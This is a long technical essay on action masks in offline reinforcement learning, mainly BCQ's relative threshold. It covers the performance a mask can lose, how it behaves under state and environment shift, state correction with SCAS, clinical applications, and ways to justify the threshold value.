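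Newer work shows that a model can sometimes learn, without a teacher, to solve problems it failed in every sampled attempt before reinforcement learning. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then gave it problems whose ordinary solutions were too long for its output limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts by combining several rules into one valid step.

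The result also held for a pretrained language model simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four levels within 16 attempts, while the base model rarely solved any in 1,024. Its new shortcuts worked with different variable names, so it hadn't just memorised strings. The output limit made shortcuts unusually valuable, and the small model found them only if its earlier training had included chains of simplifying steps. But the experiment refutes the general claim that reinforcement learning can only repeat complete solutions the base model produces at a practical rate.

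None of these models had an explicit mask, so every possible answer kept some probability. The limit comes from learning only from answers that the model samples, and longer training or a hint can overcome it. A mask would still forbid an excluded token no matter how many examples showed it succeeding.

The two limits also exclude different solutions. Suppose a solution has 199 steps with probability 0.99 each and one step with probability 0.05, where the alternative action has probability 0.95. The base model produces this solution about once in 148 attempts, so pass@256 would usually count the problem as solved, but a mask with a threshold of 0.3 excludes it because of the one unlikely step. Now suppose a solution has 40 steps, each with probability 0.4 against 0.6 for the alternative. The mask allows every step, but the chance of sampling the whole solution is about one in 10¹⁶. High pass@k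 for a base model therefore doesn't show that masking it would lose little performance.

### What makes the loss large or small

How much performance a mask loses depends on what it is compared with. A mask that allows only likely human Go moves could fall far short of the best possible strategy. But it may do almost as well as another learner that has only the same records, because that learner also has no good way to recognise that AlphaGo's move 37 is strong. Most of the avoidable loss comes from excluding actions that are rare but well recorded, such as one with 500 records out of 50,000.

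More varied data reduces the performance lost to the mask if it makes good actions likely enough to pass the threshold. A masked learner can combine the strengths of several different couriers, but it has almost nothing to combine if the data comes from a single consistent one. Adding a few unusual trips doesn't help if the mask excludes the actions that made them unusual.

Skilled demonstrators leave less room for improvement, but their skill is hard to judge from the records. A demonstrator who is better than other people may still be far from the best possible performance. Go professionals were the best players in the world and had centuries of theory to draw on, yet AlphaGo Zero found much better play.

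A reliable simulator or checker makes the largest difference, because it can show whether a rare action is brilliant or disastrous before anyone relies on it. The mask then excludes actions whose value the learner could have found out. The same is true if the learner can practise later. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that actions with almost no probability after offline training may be hard to recover, even when practice would show that they are good. An explicit mask is at least easier to undo than a policy that has learned to avoid these actions, since the user can lower τ once there is a way to test them.

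## Does a mask still protect in unfamiliar states and changed environments?

Losing some strong but unusual strategies might be acceptable if the mask kept the learner safe in every state and environment. The mask's protection depends on which of these differ from the recorded data: the learner's actions, the states it reaches or the effects of its actions.

### Policy shift

The mask works as intended in a state with plenty of records. Suppose the behaviour policy visited a state 1,000 times and took its most common action on 400 of those visits. If the imitation model is accurate, any action that passes a relative threshold of 0.3 has at least 120 records, so the learner is choosing among actions whose values it could check against data. In a state with five visits, the same rule guarantees almost no records, which is why some researchers filter on states as well as actions.

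The mask protects throughout training, because the algorithm computes targets only from recorded states. The evidence is also strongest for training, and comes mainly from the Atari test and from Hossain and colleagues' counts of how often an unrestricted learner leaves the data's support.

The finished policy, however, has to act in states that may not be in the records. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls generalising to such states the main bottleneck for current offline methods.

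### The imitation model outside its data

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons a learner can end up in an unfamiliar state. It may take an unfamiliar action, chance may give it an unusual start or an unusual result from a familiar action, or something such as wind or a person may push it. A mask reduces only the first risk.

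Once the learner is in such a state, the mask is only as good as the imitation model's guess about what the demonstrator would have done there. Suppose a driving instructor always kept to the middle of the lane, and the learner's car has drifted to the outer edge of a mountain road. Here are two guesses that an imitation model might make:

| Action | True value | Learned value | Confident model (ratio) | Uncertain model (ratio) |
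|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer back | 10 | 10 | 0.06 (0.07) | 0.34 (0.94) |
| Straight on | −50 | −50 | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.36 (1.00) |
| Steer outwards | −50 | 25 | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.30 (0.83) |

The confident model carries over the instructor's habit of driving straight on. With a threshold of 0.3, it permits only that action, and the car leaves the road. This would happen even if every learned value were right, so the mask causes the accident. The uncertain model permits all three actions. The learner then picks the action with the highest learned value, 25, and the car leaves the road on the same side. That value is an extrapolation error of the kind the mask is supposed to stop.

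A relative threshold can't distinguish a state in which experts disagree from one in which the imitation model has no basis for predicting what experts would do. In both cases the model gives the actions similar probabilities, so the mask allows nearly all of them.

False confidence could arise if the gap between the raw scores for "straight on" and "steer back" grew in proportion to the car's distance from the middle of the lane. A gap of 1 at half a metre would become 4 at two metres, and the ratio for steering back would fall from e⁻¹, or 0.37, to e⁻⁴, or 0.02. The mask would then allow steering back near the middle but block it at the edge, where the car needs it most, even though no record supports the change.

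In their 2022 comparison of cloning with offline learning, Kumar and colleagues assumed that a cloned policy acts uniformly at random outside its data. An imitation model that did this would give every action the same probability, so every ratio would be 1 and the mask would exclude nothing. Real networks don't reliably become this uncertain. The neural model that Raghu and colleagues tested was sometimes confidently wrong even about patients from the same source as its training data. An imitation model is well calibrated if, for example, actions to which it gives probability 0.3 occur 30 per cent of the time. Direct measurements of calibration in states far from the model's data are hard to find.

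The closest evidence comes from Park and Levine's OCBench, a set of 28 simulated robot tasks with scripted demonstrators that imitate human habits. They rescaled some of the inputs to a cloned policy, which doesn't change the information it gets. Training and validation errors were almost identical, but success rates differed greatly. On one task, they also compared the cloned policies' actions with the scripted demonstrator's in the states the policies actually reached. The policies' errors in those states differed, and tracked success better than validation error did. A user who checks an imitation model only on held-out records therefore can't tell which of two equally accurate models will give the better mask in new states.

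### How small errors add up

An imitator's own mistakes can take it to unfamiliar states. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates the problem with an imitator that errs with probability ε at each step and cannot recover after its first error in a run of H steps. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the imitator loses that step and all later ones, or H − t + 1 steps. If ε is 0.001, the expected loss is 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If the imitator could recover by the next step after each error, it would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 steps on average.

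Recovering from mistakes therefore matters more than accuracy on the usual path. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that a learner loses at most uTε in performance relative to the expert over T steps if one wrong action loses at most u when the expert takes over afterwards. But ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits, and one can't measure that rate from recordings of an expert.

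The quadratic growth isn't inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the −log p loss, the same loss that trains the discrete mask's imitation model. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly, and the policy uses the same network at every step, the shortfall is at most of the order of

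R × log(number of candidate policies) / n

R is the largest total reward and n is the number of recorded runs. The limit doesn't include the length of the task, so it grows with length only if R does. When Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the normalised shortfall didn't grow with longer runs. Quadratic growth can still be unavoidable if the expert acts partly at random and rewards add up over the run. Foster and colleagues also expect instability in practice, and think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain it.

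Their result covers a policy trained to copy the expert. A masked learner is instead trained to depart from the expert wherever another permitted action has a higher learned value, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it.

Suppose the instructor steers straight with probability 0.6 and nudges the car 10 cm to the left or right with probability 0.2 each. A nudge has a ratio of 0.33 and passes the mask. The instructor's nudges mostly cancel out, so after ten steps the car is typically within about 20 cm of its original line. If the learned values slightly favour the right, the learner can nudge right ten times and end up a metre from that line.

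Once the car drifts into unfamiliar states, the mask does not favor actions that would bring it back. It checks only how likely the imitation model finds each action in the current state, and ignores where the action will take the car. That likelihood is a guess unless the records include recoveries from such a drift, as noisy demonstrations do.

### The best imitator may not make the best mask

The OCBench results are a reason to be cautious about choosing the imitation model that performs best when it acts by itself. On the two tasks for which Park and Levine plotted both measures, the policy with the lowest validation loss did substantially worse than the overfitted one at the end of training. On two tasks, more demonstrations from the same source made performance slightly worse, and a larger network didn't remove the effect.

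They suggest that an overfitted policy may follow the nearest recorded movement more closely, which would keep it out of unfamiliar states. They leave a direct test for later work.

They didn't study masks, so what this means for masks is an inference. Suppose demonstrators choose three actions with frequencies of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and an overfitted model outputs 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. This model may do well as an actor because it usually picks the most common action. As a mask with a threshold of 0.3, it forbids the second action, which demonstrators took 35 per cent of the time, because the ratio of that action's probability to the most likely action's has dropped from 0.64 to 0.09. Only the most common action is then allowed, so the value function has no effect on the choice.

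An imitation model may also perform badly on its own and still make a good mask. On two OCBench tasks, policies that chose one movement at a time failed almost completely, even with an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 movements at once did much better. Part of the reason seems to be that demonstrators follow a plan that the current state doesn't reveal. Suppose half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. An imitator that chooses afresh at each step may switch sides halfway and hit the obstacle, even though it correctly gives each side a probability of 0.5. A mask based on those probabilities would allow both sides, and the learner could use its value function to pick one and keep to it.

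So the imitation model with the highest success rate may not have the best probabilities for a mask. A developer has to test the model's probabilities, or the masked learner, rather than rely on the success rate.

### Teaching the learner to steer back

Some methods train the recovery directly. The one that Mao and colleagues propose, SCAS, first learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. It then trains the policy as follows:

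1. Take a recorded state s and the state s′ that followed it.
2. Add random noise to s, giving a nearby state ŝ that may not be in the data.
3. Ask the dynamics model where the policy's action would lead from ŝ.
4. Penalise the squared distance between that prediction and s′, multiplied by e^(α(V(s′) − V(s))).

V is the learned value of a state, so the last factor gives more weight to recorded steps that led to states with higher values. The policy also maximises Q, as usual. If the instructor's car stayed in the middle of the lane and the noise moves it 30 cm to the right, driving straight keeps it 30 cm from the middle and incurs a penalty of 900 before weighting. An action that brings it back to 10 cm from the middle reduces the penalty to 100, so the policy learns to steer back although no instructor showed it how.

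Mao and colleagues compared SCAS with two earlier state-correction methods, SDC and OSR, and with several ordinary ones. One of these, implicit Q-learning, avoids evaluating unrecorded actions but has no state correction. The table gives total scores on standard simulated tasks, where 100 per dataset is roughly expert level:

| Method | Walking and running (12 datasets) | Mazes (6 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
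| Plain cloning | 473 | 124 |
| TD3+BC | 699 | 120 |
| CQL | 709 | 218 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 719 | 392 |
| OSR | 607 | 185 |
| SDC | 715 | 289 |
| SCAS | 810 | 411 |

SCAS has the highest totals, but they're weaker evidence for state correction than they look. Two hopping-robot datasets account for about two thirds of its lead over SDC. In the mazes, implicit Q-learning scores close to SCAS without any state correction. SDC and OSR try to return the learner to any familiar state, good or bad, and their lower totals suggest that this isn't enough. When Mao and colleagues set α to zero, which removes the preference for better states, SCAS also did worse.

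A more direct test trained the policies on the normal data, then added random noise to the robots' actions during some steps of each run. SCAS beat TD3+BC, CQL and SDC at every level of disturbance and lost less performance as the disturbance grew. In a separate check on a running robot, CQL and TD3+BC often reached unfamiliar states of very low value, while SCAS stayed almost entirely among states like those in the data.

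The disturbance test left out plain cloning, and neither experiment included BCQ, so we don't know how a masked learner would have done. But TD3+BC and CQL both discourage unfamiliar actions, and their failures suggest that this isn't enough to keep a learner in familiar states.

State correction can also be unreliable in unfamiliar states, because the dynamics model is extrapolating at ŝ, just as the imitation model is, and the noise covers only states near the recorded ones. SCAS was also designed mainly for continuous movements. Adding noise to a position is easy, but it's less clear what a small disturbance to a discrete state would be.

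### When past practice stops working

The mask can fail when the environment changes, even if the state is familiar and the imitation model is accurate. Suppose that at a junction the instructor braked late and firmly 85 per cent of the time, early and gently 10 per cent of the time, and not at all the other 5 per cent. With a threshold of 0.3, the mask permits only late, firm braking. If the road is icy and only early, gentle braking works, the mask blocks the action the learner needs.

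The learned values are also out of date, so removing the mask wouldn't be enough to keep the car safe. But suppose someone updates the values with data from a few drives on ice, and gentle braking now has the highest estimate. A mask built from the old records still blocks it, because its ratio is 0.12. The user has to lower the threshold or retrain the imitation model on drivers who have adapted to the ice.

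Past practice can still be a good guide after a change, for instance if the instructor always left a long gap to the car in front. Few experiments address which effect dominates.

### Tests on new levels and instructions

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of a masked learner with plain cloning. The researchers used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that can generate an unlimited number of levels. Each level has its own layout, appearance and dynamics, but the reward stays the same, so a new level combines state shift with environment change. The learners trained on a million steps of expert play from 200 levels. The masked learner was discrete BCQ with a relative threshold of 0.5, which the researchers chose by testing 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on separate levels.

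On new levels, cloning beat BCQ in 14 of the 16 games. With a mixture of expert and mediocre play, it won in 12. These are average scores from the expert data for five of the games, including the two that BCQ won:

| Game | Cloning, training levels | Cloning, new levels | BCQ, training levels | BCQ, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
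| Fruitbot | 27.4 | 21.2 | 14.7 | 11.5 |
| Bossfight | 7.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Starpilot | 20.9 | 17.7 | 25.9 | 22.2 |

Cloning also beat BCQ in 14 of the 16 games on the training levels, so most of BCQ's disadvantage on unfamiliar levels was there before the levels changed. The share of its training-level score that each method kept gives a rough measure of the effect of the change. Cloning kept the larger share in nine games and BCQ in seven. BCQ's score collapsed in Miner, while the two methods lost about the same proportion in Fruitbot and Starpilot. On this evidence, the mask doesn't protect against the drop in score on new levels or make it much worse.

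Mediratta and colleagues think offline reinforcement learning does badly because it avoids actions it hasn't seen, whereas cloning finds the most similar training state and acts accordingly. This explanation doesn't fit the discrete mask well, because a mask that is too strict turns the learner into an imitator. BCQ performed far worse than cloning, so it must either have chosen badly among the actions its mask permitted or have had a worse imitation model than the separately trained one. Both are plausible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

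When the researchers trained and tested on a single level with mixed-quality data, the offline learners generally matched or beat cloning, as in earlier work. This no longer held when the data came from many levels. Every method, including BCQ, scored clearly higher on new levels when the same million steps were spread over more levels, up to 100,000. Using ten times as many steps from the original 200 levels hardly raised scores.

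They also tested WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the learner has to find and buy a product that matches a description. New instructions change both the starting state and the reward. BCQ bought exactly the right product slightly more often than cloning on the training instructions, but cloning did so more often on new ones. Cloning had the higher average score on both sets of instructions.

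These tests had no unconstrained offline learner, so they can't show whether a mask is better than no mask. They also don't show that masks are worse than other constraints. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports scores for BCQ, CQL and implicit Q-learning on new levels of seven Procgen games. BCQ was the best of the three in two games and the worst in one, and most of the differences were small.

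Cloning doesn't always perform best on new tasks, either. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared it with two other offline methods, CQL and Oryx, on unseen tasks in four environments where several agents cooperate. Oryx came first and CQL last in the two environments where the data were mostly expert play, while CQL came first in the other two. None of the methods used an explicit mask, but the result fits the usual pattern that learned values help most when the data are of mixed quality.

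### Uneven caution

How strict a constraint is may matter less than whether it is equally strict in states that call for the same behaviour. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studies problems with such equivalent states, such as a robot arm reaching for a target from different directions. It proves that, under idealised conditions, a learner can underestimate values by any amount and still perform perfectly in new situations, as long as it underestimates them equally in equivalent states. A learner whose underestimates are much smaller but uneven can fail.

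They tested this on a simulated arm that trained from four positions a quarter turn apart and then had to reach from any angle. The arm stayed close to the best possible performance when the underestimates were uniform, even at up to ten times the highest possible return, but its performance on new angles fell as uneven underestimates grew.

A mask is likely to permit different actions in equivalent states, because it depends on what demonstrators happened to do. If they used a quick reach from the north and only a slow one from the east, the mask permits the quick reach only from the north. The learner may then treat direction as important when it isn't. Weltevrede and colleagues, who didn't test masks, recommend training the final policy to act consistently in equivalent states, which worked better than adding rotated copies of the records to the dataset. That requires someone to know which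 states are equivalent.

### Data from elsewhere

Using a learner at another hospital realistically tests both state shift and environment change, because the patients, equipment and practices differ. Most published results are for learners without a mask.

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes GLUCOSE, a system trained on recorded treatment. On test patients from its original source, its estimated return was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for clinicians. On an external dataset, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02, so the estimated advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39.

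Some of that drop probably comes from how the developers chose the model rather than from the change of patients. They trained 200 models and picked the one that looked best on the internal test set, which biases the internal figure upwards. Both advantages are also off-policy estimates, and nobody treated patients according to the system. The comparison included no imitation model or mask, so we can't tell whether staying closer to the clinicians would have preserved more of the benefit.

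*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) addresses the worry about habits more directly, by testing two sepsis systems on a different intensive-care database, MIMIC-IV, without retraining them. On a sensitivity test where lower is better, MedDT, which relies on correlations among past treatment choices, scored 0.10, while HCT-RL, which relies on how the patient's physiological state develops, scored 0.01. The gap was wider than on the original data. MedDT isn't a masked learner, and the two systems differ in more than their use of past choices, so this is only indirect evidence that tying a learner to past practice makes it fragile.

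### What to do when the mask is unreliable

A system that can detect when its mask is unreliable can imitate, abstain or hand over to a person, but detecting this is difficult. An alarm that sounds when the imitation model's top probability falls below 0.5 would catch the uncertain model on the mountain road, at 0.36, but miss the confident one, at 0.92.

Distance from the recorded data is a better sign that a state is unfamiliar, if someone can define that distance sensibly. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) trained versions of BCQ with two kinds of imitation model, a neural network and one that looks up the nearest recorded patients. The look-up version could also flag a state when the nearest patients are far away.

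Checking a whole group of patients can reveal a change that no single case shows. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* estimated the death rate under its model of clinicians' choices and compared it with the actual rate in held-out patients. A large difference would mean that clinicians had changed their behaviour or that the model's states left out something they used. A small difference is less informative, because errors in different subgroups can cancel out.

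Imitation is a sensible fallback when the state is familiar and only the value estimates are uncertain, which is how SPIBB uses it. It works poorly on the mountain road because the imitation model itself has failed. There, the confident model drives straight on, and the uncertain one picks actions almost at random.

Abstaining works only if there is an action that is safe in almost every state. A delivery robot can usually stop, but for a child on heart-lung support, leaving the settings alone is a treatment decision that may be wrong.

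A person can notice ice that no record mentions, and may know what to do about it. Asking a person for help also produces data that the imitation model lacks. In DAgger, a method from Ross and colleagues, the learner acts, an expert labels the states it reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. Repeating this teaches the learner to recover from its own mistakes. The pessimistic imitator and the agent that Plaut and colleagues studied also ask for help instead of guessing.

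Asking an expert for help takes the expert's time, and it only works if the expert can answer before it's too late. If a hospital adjusts a setting once an hour, there is time to call a doctor. A self-driving car has to alert an instructor while it is still in its lane, because by the time it reaches the edge of the road, it is too late to wait for an answer.

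## Can the threshold be justified?

In an Atari game with 18 possible actions, a mask with a relative threshold of 0.3 makes the learner copy the data-collecting agent in most states. A threshold of 0.005 would allow most of the actions that agent took, including random ones. The general argument for using a mask applies to both thresholds, so choosing a particular one requires a separate justification.

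### Where 0.3 came from

Fujimoto and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for all nine games in their Atari test. They list the value without giving a reason, report only minimal tuning for any of the methods, and don't show how BCQ scores at other thresholds. Minimal tuning is defensible in a benchmark, because tuning one's own method more than its rivals would make the comparison unfair. But the test shows only that 0.3 gave good scores once, on data from one kind of agent.

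Two open-source reinforcement learning libraries, d3rlpy and Tianshou, later made 0.3 the default threshold. In d3rlpy, it is one of the defaults taken from the Atari test, along with the learning rate and a batch size of 32, so a hospital programmer who accepts them gets a threshold chosen for video games. The setting's name in d3rlpy, "action_flexibility", is misleading because raising the value leaves the learner with fewer actions.

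Tianshou's code computes the mask from raw scores, without converting them to probabilities. It subtracts the highest score in the state from each action's score and removes the action if the difference is below ln 0.3, or about −1.2. This is equivalent to removing actions less than 0.3 times as likely as the most likely action, because softmax turns differences between raw scores into ratios between probabilities.

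The two libraries' defaults can produce different masks even with the same τ. Both penalise large raw scores in the imitation model, as Fujimoto and colleagues did, but Tianshou keeps the original penalty weight of 0.01 while d3rlpy uses 0.5 by default. Suppose a state has two actions and the behaviour policy takes the rarer one 10 per cent of the time, so the true ratio is 0.11. If both libraries penalise the average squared raw score, a fully trained model gives a ratio of about 0.12 with the weaker penalty and 0.44 with the stronger one. At τ = 0.3, the rarer action would then be forbidden in Tianshou and allowed in d3rlpy.

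Some researchers have tried other values. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) searched eight thresholds on the records of 19,287 sepsis patients. In *Efficient Learning of High Level Plans from Play* (2023), Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues used an absolute threshold to train a robot, and varied it to see how it affected the speed of learning. Mediratta and colleagues tried three values on the Procgen games.

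| Data | Thresholds tried | Threshold used | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | None reported | 0.3 | Minimal tuning |
| Procgen games | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 | Scores on separate levels |
| Sepsis records | Eight, from 0 to 0.999 | 0.5 | Off-policy evaluation |
| Robot play (absolute) | Several, from 0 upwards | 0.01 | Fixed in advance, with a separate sweep |

Both offline searches ended at 0.5, which is stricter than the default, but this is weak support for 0.5. On Procgen, BCQ still did worse than plain cloning in 14 of 16 games, and the sepsis researchers selected policies by a method that probably favours strict masks.

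Other clinical researchers give reasons for using a constraint, but not for how tight it should be. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* uses BCQ because an ordinary deep Q-network tends to assign treatments at random in states the records rarely contain. It also describes the constraint as a term that encourages the policy to stay close to its initial form, which would be a penalty rather than a mask. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) tested a BCQ variant on simulated datasets of 100 to 10,000 steps, in which many of the recorded choices were second-best or random. Unconstrained learners improved with more data but at best matched BCQ. These arguments would apply equally at a threshold of 0.1.

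*Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* uses the continuous version of BCQ for insulin doses, so the number of candidates and the size of the permitted adjustment replace τ. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, which presents GLUCOSE, considers BCQ but prefers CQL because it penalises unrecorded actions while still allowing some generalisation beyond the data.

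### If the best action survives the cut

Armengol Urpí and colleagues give the simplest theoretical defence of a threshold. Their robot arm chooses among ten ready-made movements, such as going to a drawer handle or opening the gripper. An imitation model is trained on recorded play, in which someone or something moves the objects around without a particular task. The model estimates how likely each movement is in each state, and a mask permits only those with a probability above 0.01. The robot then practises its tasks in simulation using only these movements.

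Call the original decision problem M. The reduced problem M′ has the same states, effects and rewards, but only the permitted actions. They proved that if the best policy for M takes only permitted actions, then the best policy for M′ is also the best for M. The proof is short:

1. A policy that takes only permitted actions behaves identically in both problems, so it has the same value in both.
2. By assumption, the best policy for M is one of these policies.
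3. A search through the permitted policies therefore finds it, and nothing in M can beat it.

Removing state-action pairs also makes learning faster. For some algorithms, the known limit on how many steps learning takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. Armengol Urpí and colleagues raised the threshold in several stages on their easier set of tasks, and the number of steps the robot needed to reach 95 per cent success fell roughly in line with the share of pairs removed.

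The assumption is plausible for this robot because a script collected the play data by checking which movements were possible in each situation and recording only those. A movement that the imitation model gives a very low probability is therefore probably impossible, like pulling a sliding door, and trying it would only waste a step. Medical records are different because doctors may hardly ever use a dose that is possible and, for some patients, the best one.

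Nobody can confirm the assumption from offline data, because that would require already knowing the best action in every state, which is what the learner is trying to find. The data can only provide evidence against it, for instance when the mask excludes an action with 500 recorded good outcomes.

The assumption is also hard to meet, because it has to hold at every step. The robot's harder tasks take an expert planner 23 steps on average. If the mask wrongly removed the needed movement with probability 1 per cent at each step, independently, a 23-step plan would remain fully available 79 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent, that would fall to 31 per cent, though the robot might sometimes find another route.

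The theorem also doesn't determine what the threshold should be. Its condition always holds at a threshold of zero, where the mask removes nothing, and raising the threshold can only break it. The reason to raise it must come from outside the theorem, such as speed for the robot or, for an offline learner, protection against errors in its value estimates. The theorem leaves out those errors. Kumar and colleagues' bound for BEAR includes both them and the loss from excluding good actions, but computing it requires the true values.

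The sweep is also incomplete on the harder tasks, where Armengol Urpí and colleagues plotted only thresholds at which every run reached 95 per cent success. They did this to avoid biased averages, since the robot often fails these tasks with little or no mask. But the same rule would also exclude a threshold so high that it removed a movement the robot needed.

They also tried a softer version that forbids no actions. It multiplies each action's softmax probability, computed from the values, by its imitation probability. This version learned both sets of tasks, but more slowly. They suggest it could help when the play data suit the task badly, which is when the assumption is most likely to fail.

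### If the low probabilities are only smoothing

A different defence starts from the fact that softmax never outputs zero. Perhaps the imitation model is the true behaviour policy with a thin layer of probability spread over everything else, and the threshold scrapes that layer off. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) made this argument for language models in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. In its simplest form:

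model's probability = (1 − s) × true probability + s × 1/m

Here s is the amount of smoothing and m is the number of actions. Every action the behaviour policy never takes gets a probability of exactly s/m, and every action it takes gets more, so a cut-off at s/m recovers the true support.

Suppose there are 25 dose combinations, smoothing is 5 per cent and the most likely combination has a probability of 0.40. The probability cut-off should be 0.05/25 = 0.002, which corresponds to a relative threshold of 0.002/0.40 = 0.005. The default relative threshold of 0.3 would remove every combination with a probability up to 0.12, which is sixty times the correct cut-off.

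More generally, the most likely of m actions has a probability of at least 1/m, so the ratio for an action that only smoothing supports is at most (s/m)/(1/m) = s. A relative threshold of s is therefore always enough to remove these actions. Smoothing can justify τ = 0.3 only if about 30 per cent of the imitation model's probability is noise, and a model that noisy would be a poor basis for a mask.

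In practice, the imitation model's errors are also uneven. A network generalises from similar states, so it may assign a never-used dose a probability of 10 per cent in one state and almost zero in another. No single cut-off then separates the true support from the rest. A user could still defend a threshold of 0.3 because value estimates for rare actions are unreliable, but that argument depends on the number of records, not on smoothing.

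Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues (2024) proposed for language models in *Turning Up the Heat*, uses a rule of the same form as BCQ's. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. The paper recommends fractions of 0.05 to 0.1, well below BCQ's default.

However, the two rules differ in how an option is chosen after the cut. With min-p, the language model draws at random from the surviving tokens, so a bad token with a 1 per cent probability appears about 1 per cent of the time. BCQ always takes the surviving action with the highest estimated value. If a bad action survives and the value function overrates it, BCQ takes it every time the learner is in that state. That's a fair reason for BCQ to be stricter, but it doesn't establish how much stricter.

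Min-p's benefits are disputed. Nguyen and colleagues reported that it produced better and more varied text than older sampling rules. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the human ratings and found min-p no better than the alternatives in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. On the benchmarks, it had no advantage once every rule had the same number of settings to choose from. Min-p therefore gives little support to BCQ's threshold. Unequal numbers of settings can also skew comparisons between masks, because the best of ten settings will usually beat the best of two even if the masks are equally good.

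### Scaling the cut-off to each state

If no fixed probability suits every state, the cut-off can depend on the state. BCQ's relative threshold does this by comparing each action's probability with that of the most likely action. A quantile rule instead keeps actions in order, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to, say, 95 per cent.

The two rules can differ a lot. If doctors use one dose half the time and ten others 5 per cent of the time each, a mask with τ = 0.3 forbids all ten, which make up half of doctors' choices. The quantile rule keeps the common dose and nine of the others. Its setting is easy to interpret, because the mask should forbid at most 5 per cent of doctors' choices in any state, and a user can check the average by counting forbidden choices in records held back from training. But a dose inside the 95 per cent isn't necessarily safe to prefer.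 In a state with twenty visits, each of the nine rarer doses has only about one record to judge it by.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, replace the cut-off with a weight. Their learner handles continuous movements and chooses as follows:

1. It generates a set of candidate actions, usually 1,024 plus one fixed candidate.
2. A separate imitation model computes the log of each candidate's probability density.
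3. The learner subtracts the average of these logs over the candidates and divides by their standard deviation, which gives each candidate a support score, z.
4. It takes the candidate with the highest value of (average Q − λ × disagreement between value networks) + w × z.

A raw log-density may range from −1 to −6 in one state and from −50 to −300 in another, so a fixed weight on it would mean something different in each. After standardisation, w is the number of points of value that one standard deviation of support is worth. The standardisation also throws information away, as an example with three candidates shows:

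| Candidate | Log-density in state 1 | Log-density in state 2 | z in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2.00 | 0.93 |
| B | −2 | −2.01 | 0.46 |
| C | −6 | −2.05 | −1.39 |

In state 1, the density of A is about 150 times that of C. In state 2, the density of C is only 5 per cent lower than that of A, yet C gets the same penalty. A relative threshold would distinguish these states. Neither method can detect a state in which every candidate is unfamiliar, because both compare candidates only with one another.

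Wang and colleagues still had to choose w and λ, and did so separately for different groups of tasks. For walking robots and simple mazes, w falls from 1 to 0.4 during a run and λ is 1. For mazes with a four-legged robot, w falls to 0.2 and λ is 3.5. The settings probably differ because standardisation fixes the scale of support but not that of the values.

When Wang and colleagues removed the support term, the average score fell by 11.6 points, and the share of steps with a poorly supported action (z below −2) rose from 0.7 to 21.7 per cent. So some measure of support matters when a learner searches 1,024 candidates. The change in score varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 38 points. The baseline scores aren't stable either. On one maze, GEM scores 83 points in the main comparison and 12 in a later set of results. Wang and colleagues present the standardised score as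 a setting with a consistent meaning, and don't claim that it always performs better than the raw score.

### Choosing by the cost of a mistake

A threshold could also follow from what each kind of error costs. Suppose an action with ratio r has the highest estimated value, and let q(r) be the probability that it really is better than the best alternative the mask would leave. Forbidding it when it is better costs b, and allowing it when it is worse costs c. Allowing it is worthwhile if

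q(r) × b > (1 − q(r)) × c, or equivalently q(r) > c/(b + c)

If a harmful dose is nine times as bad as a missed improvement, the learner should take the action only if q(r) is above 0.9. The threshold τ is then the ratio r at which q(r) passes 0.9. The four-action example used the same reasoning for a single action, with a break-even point of 64 per cent.

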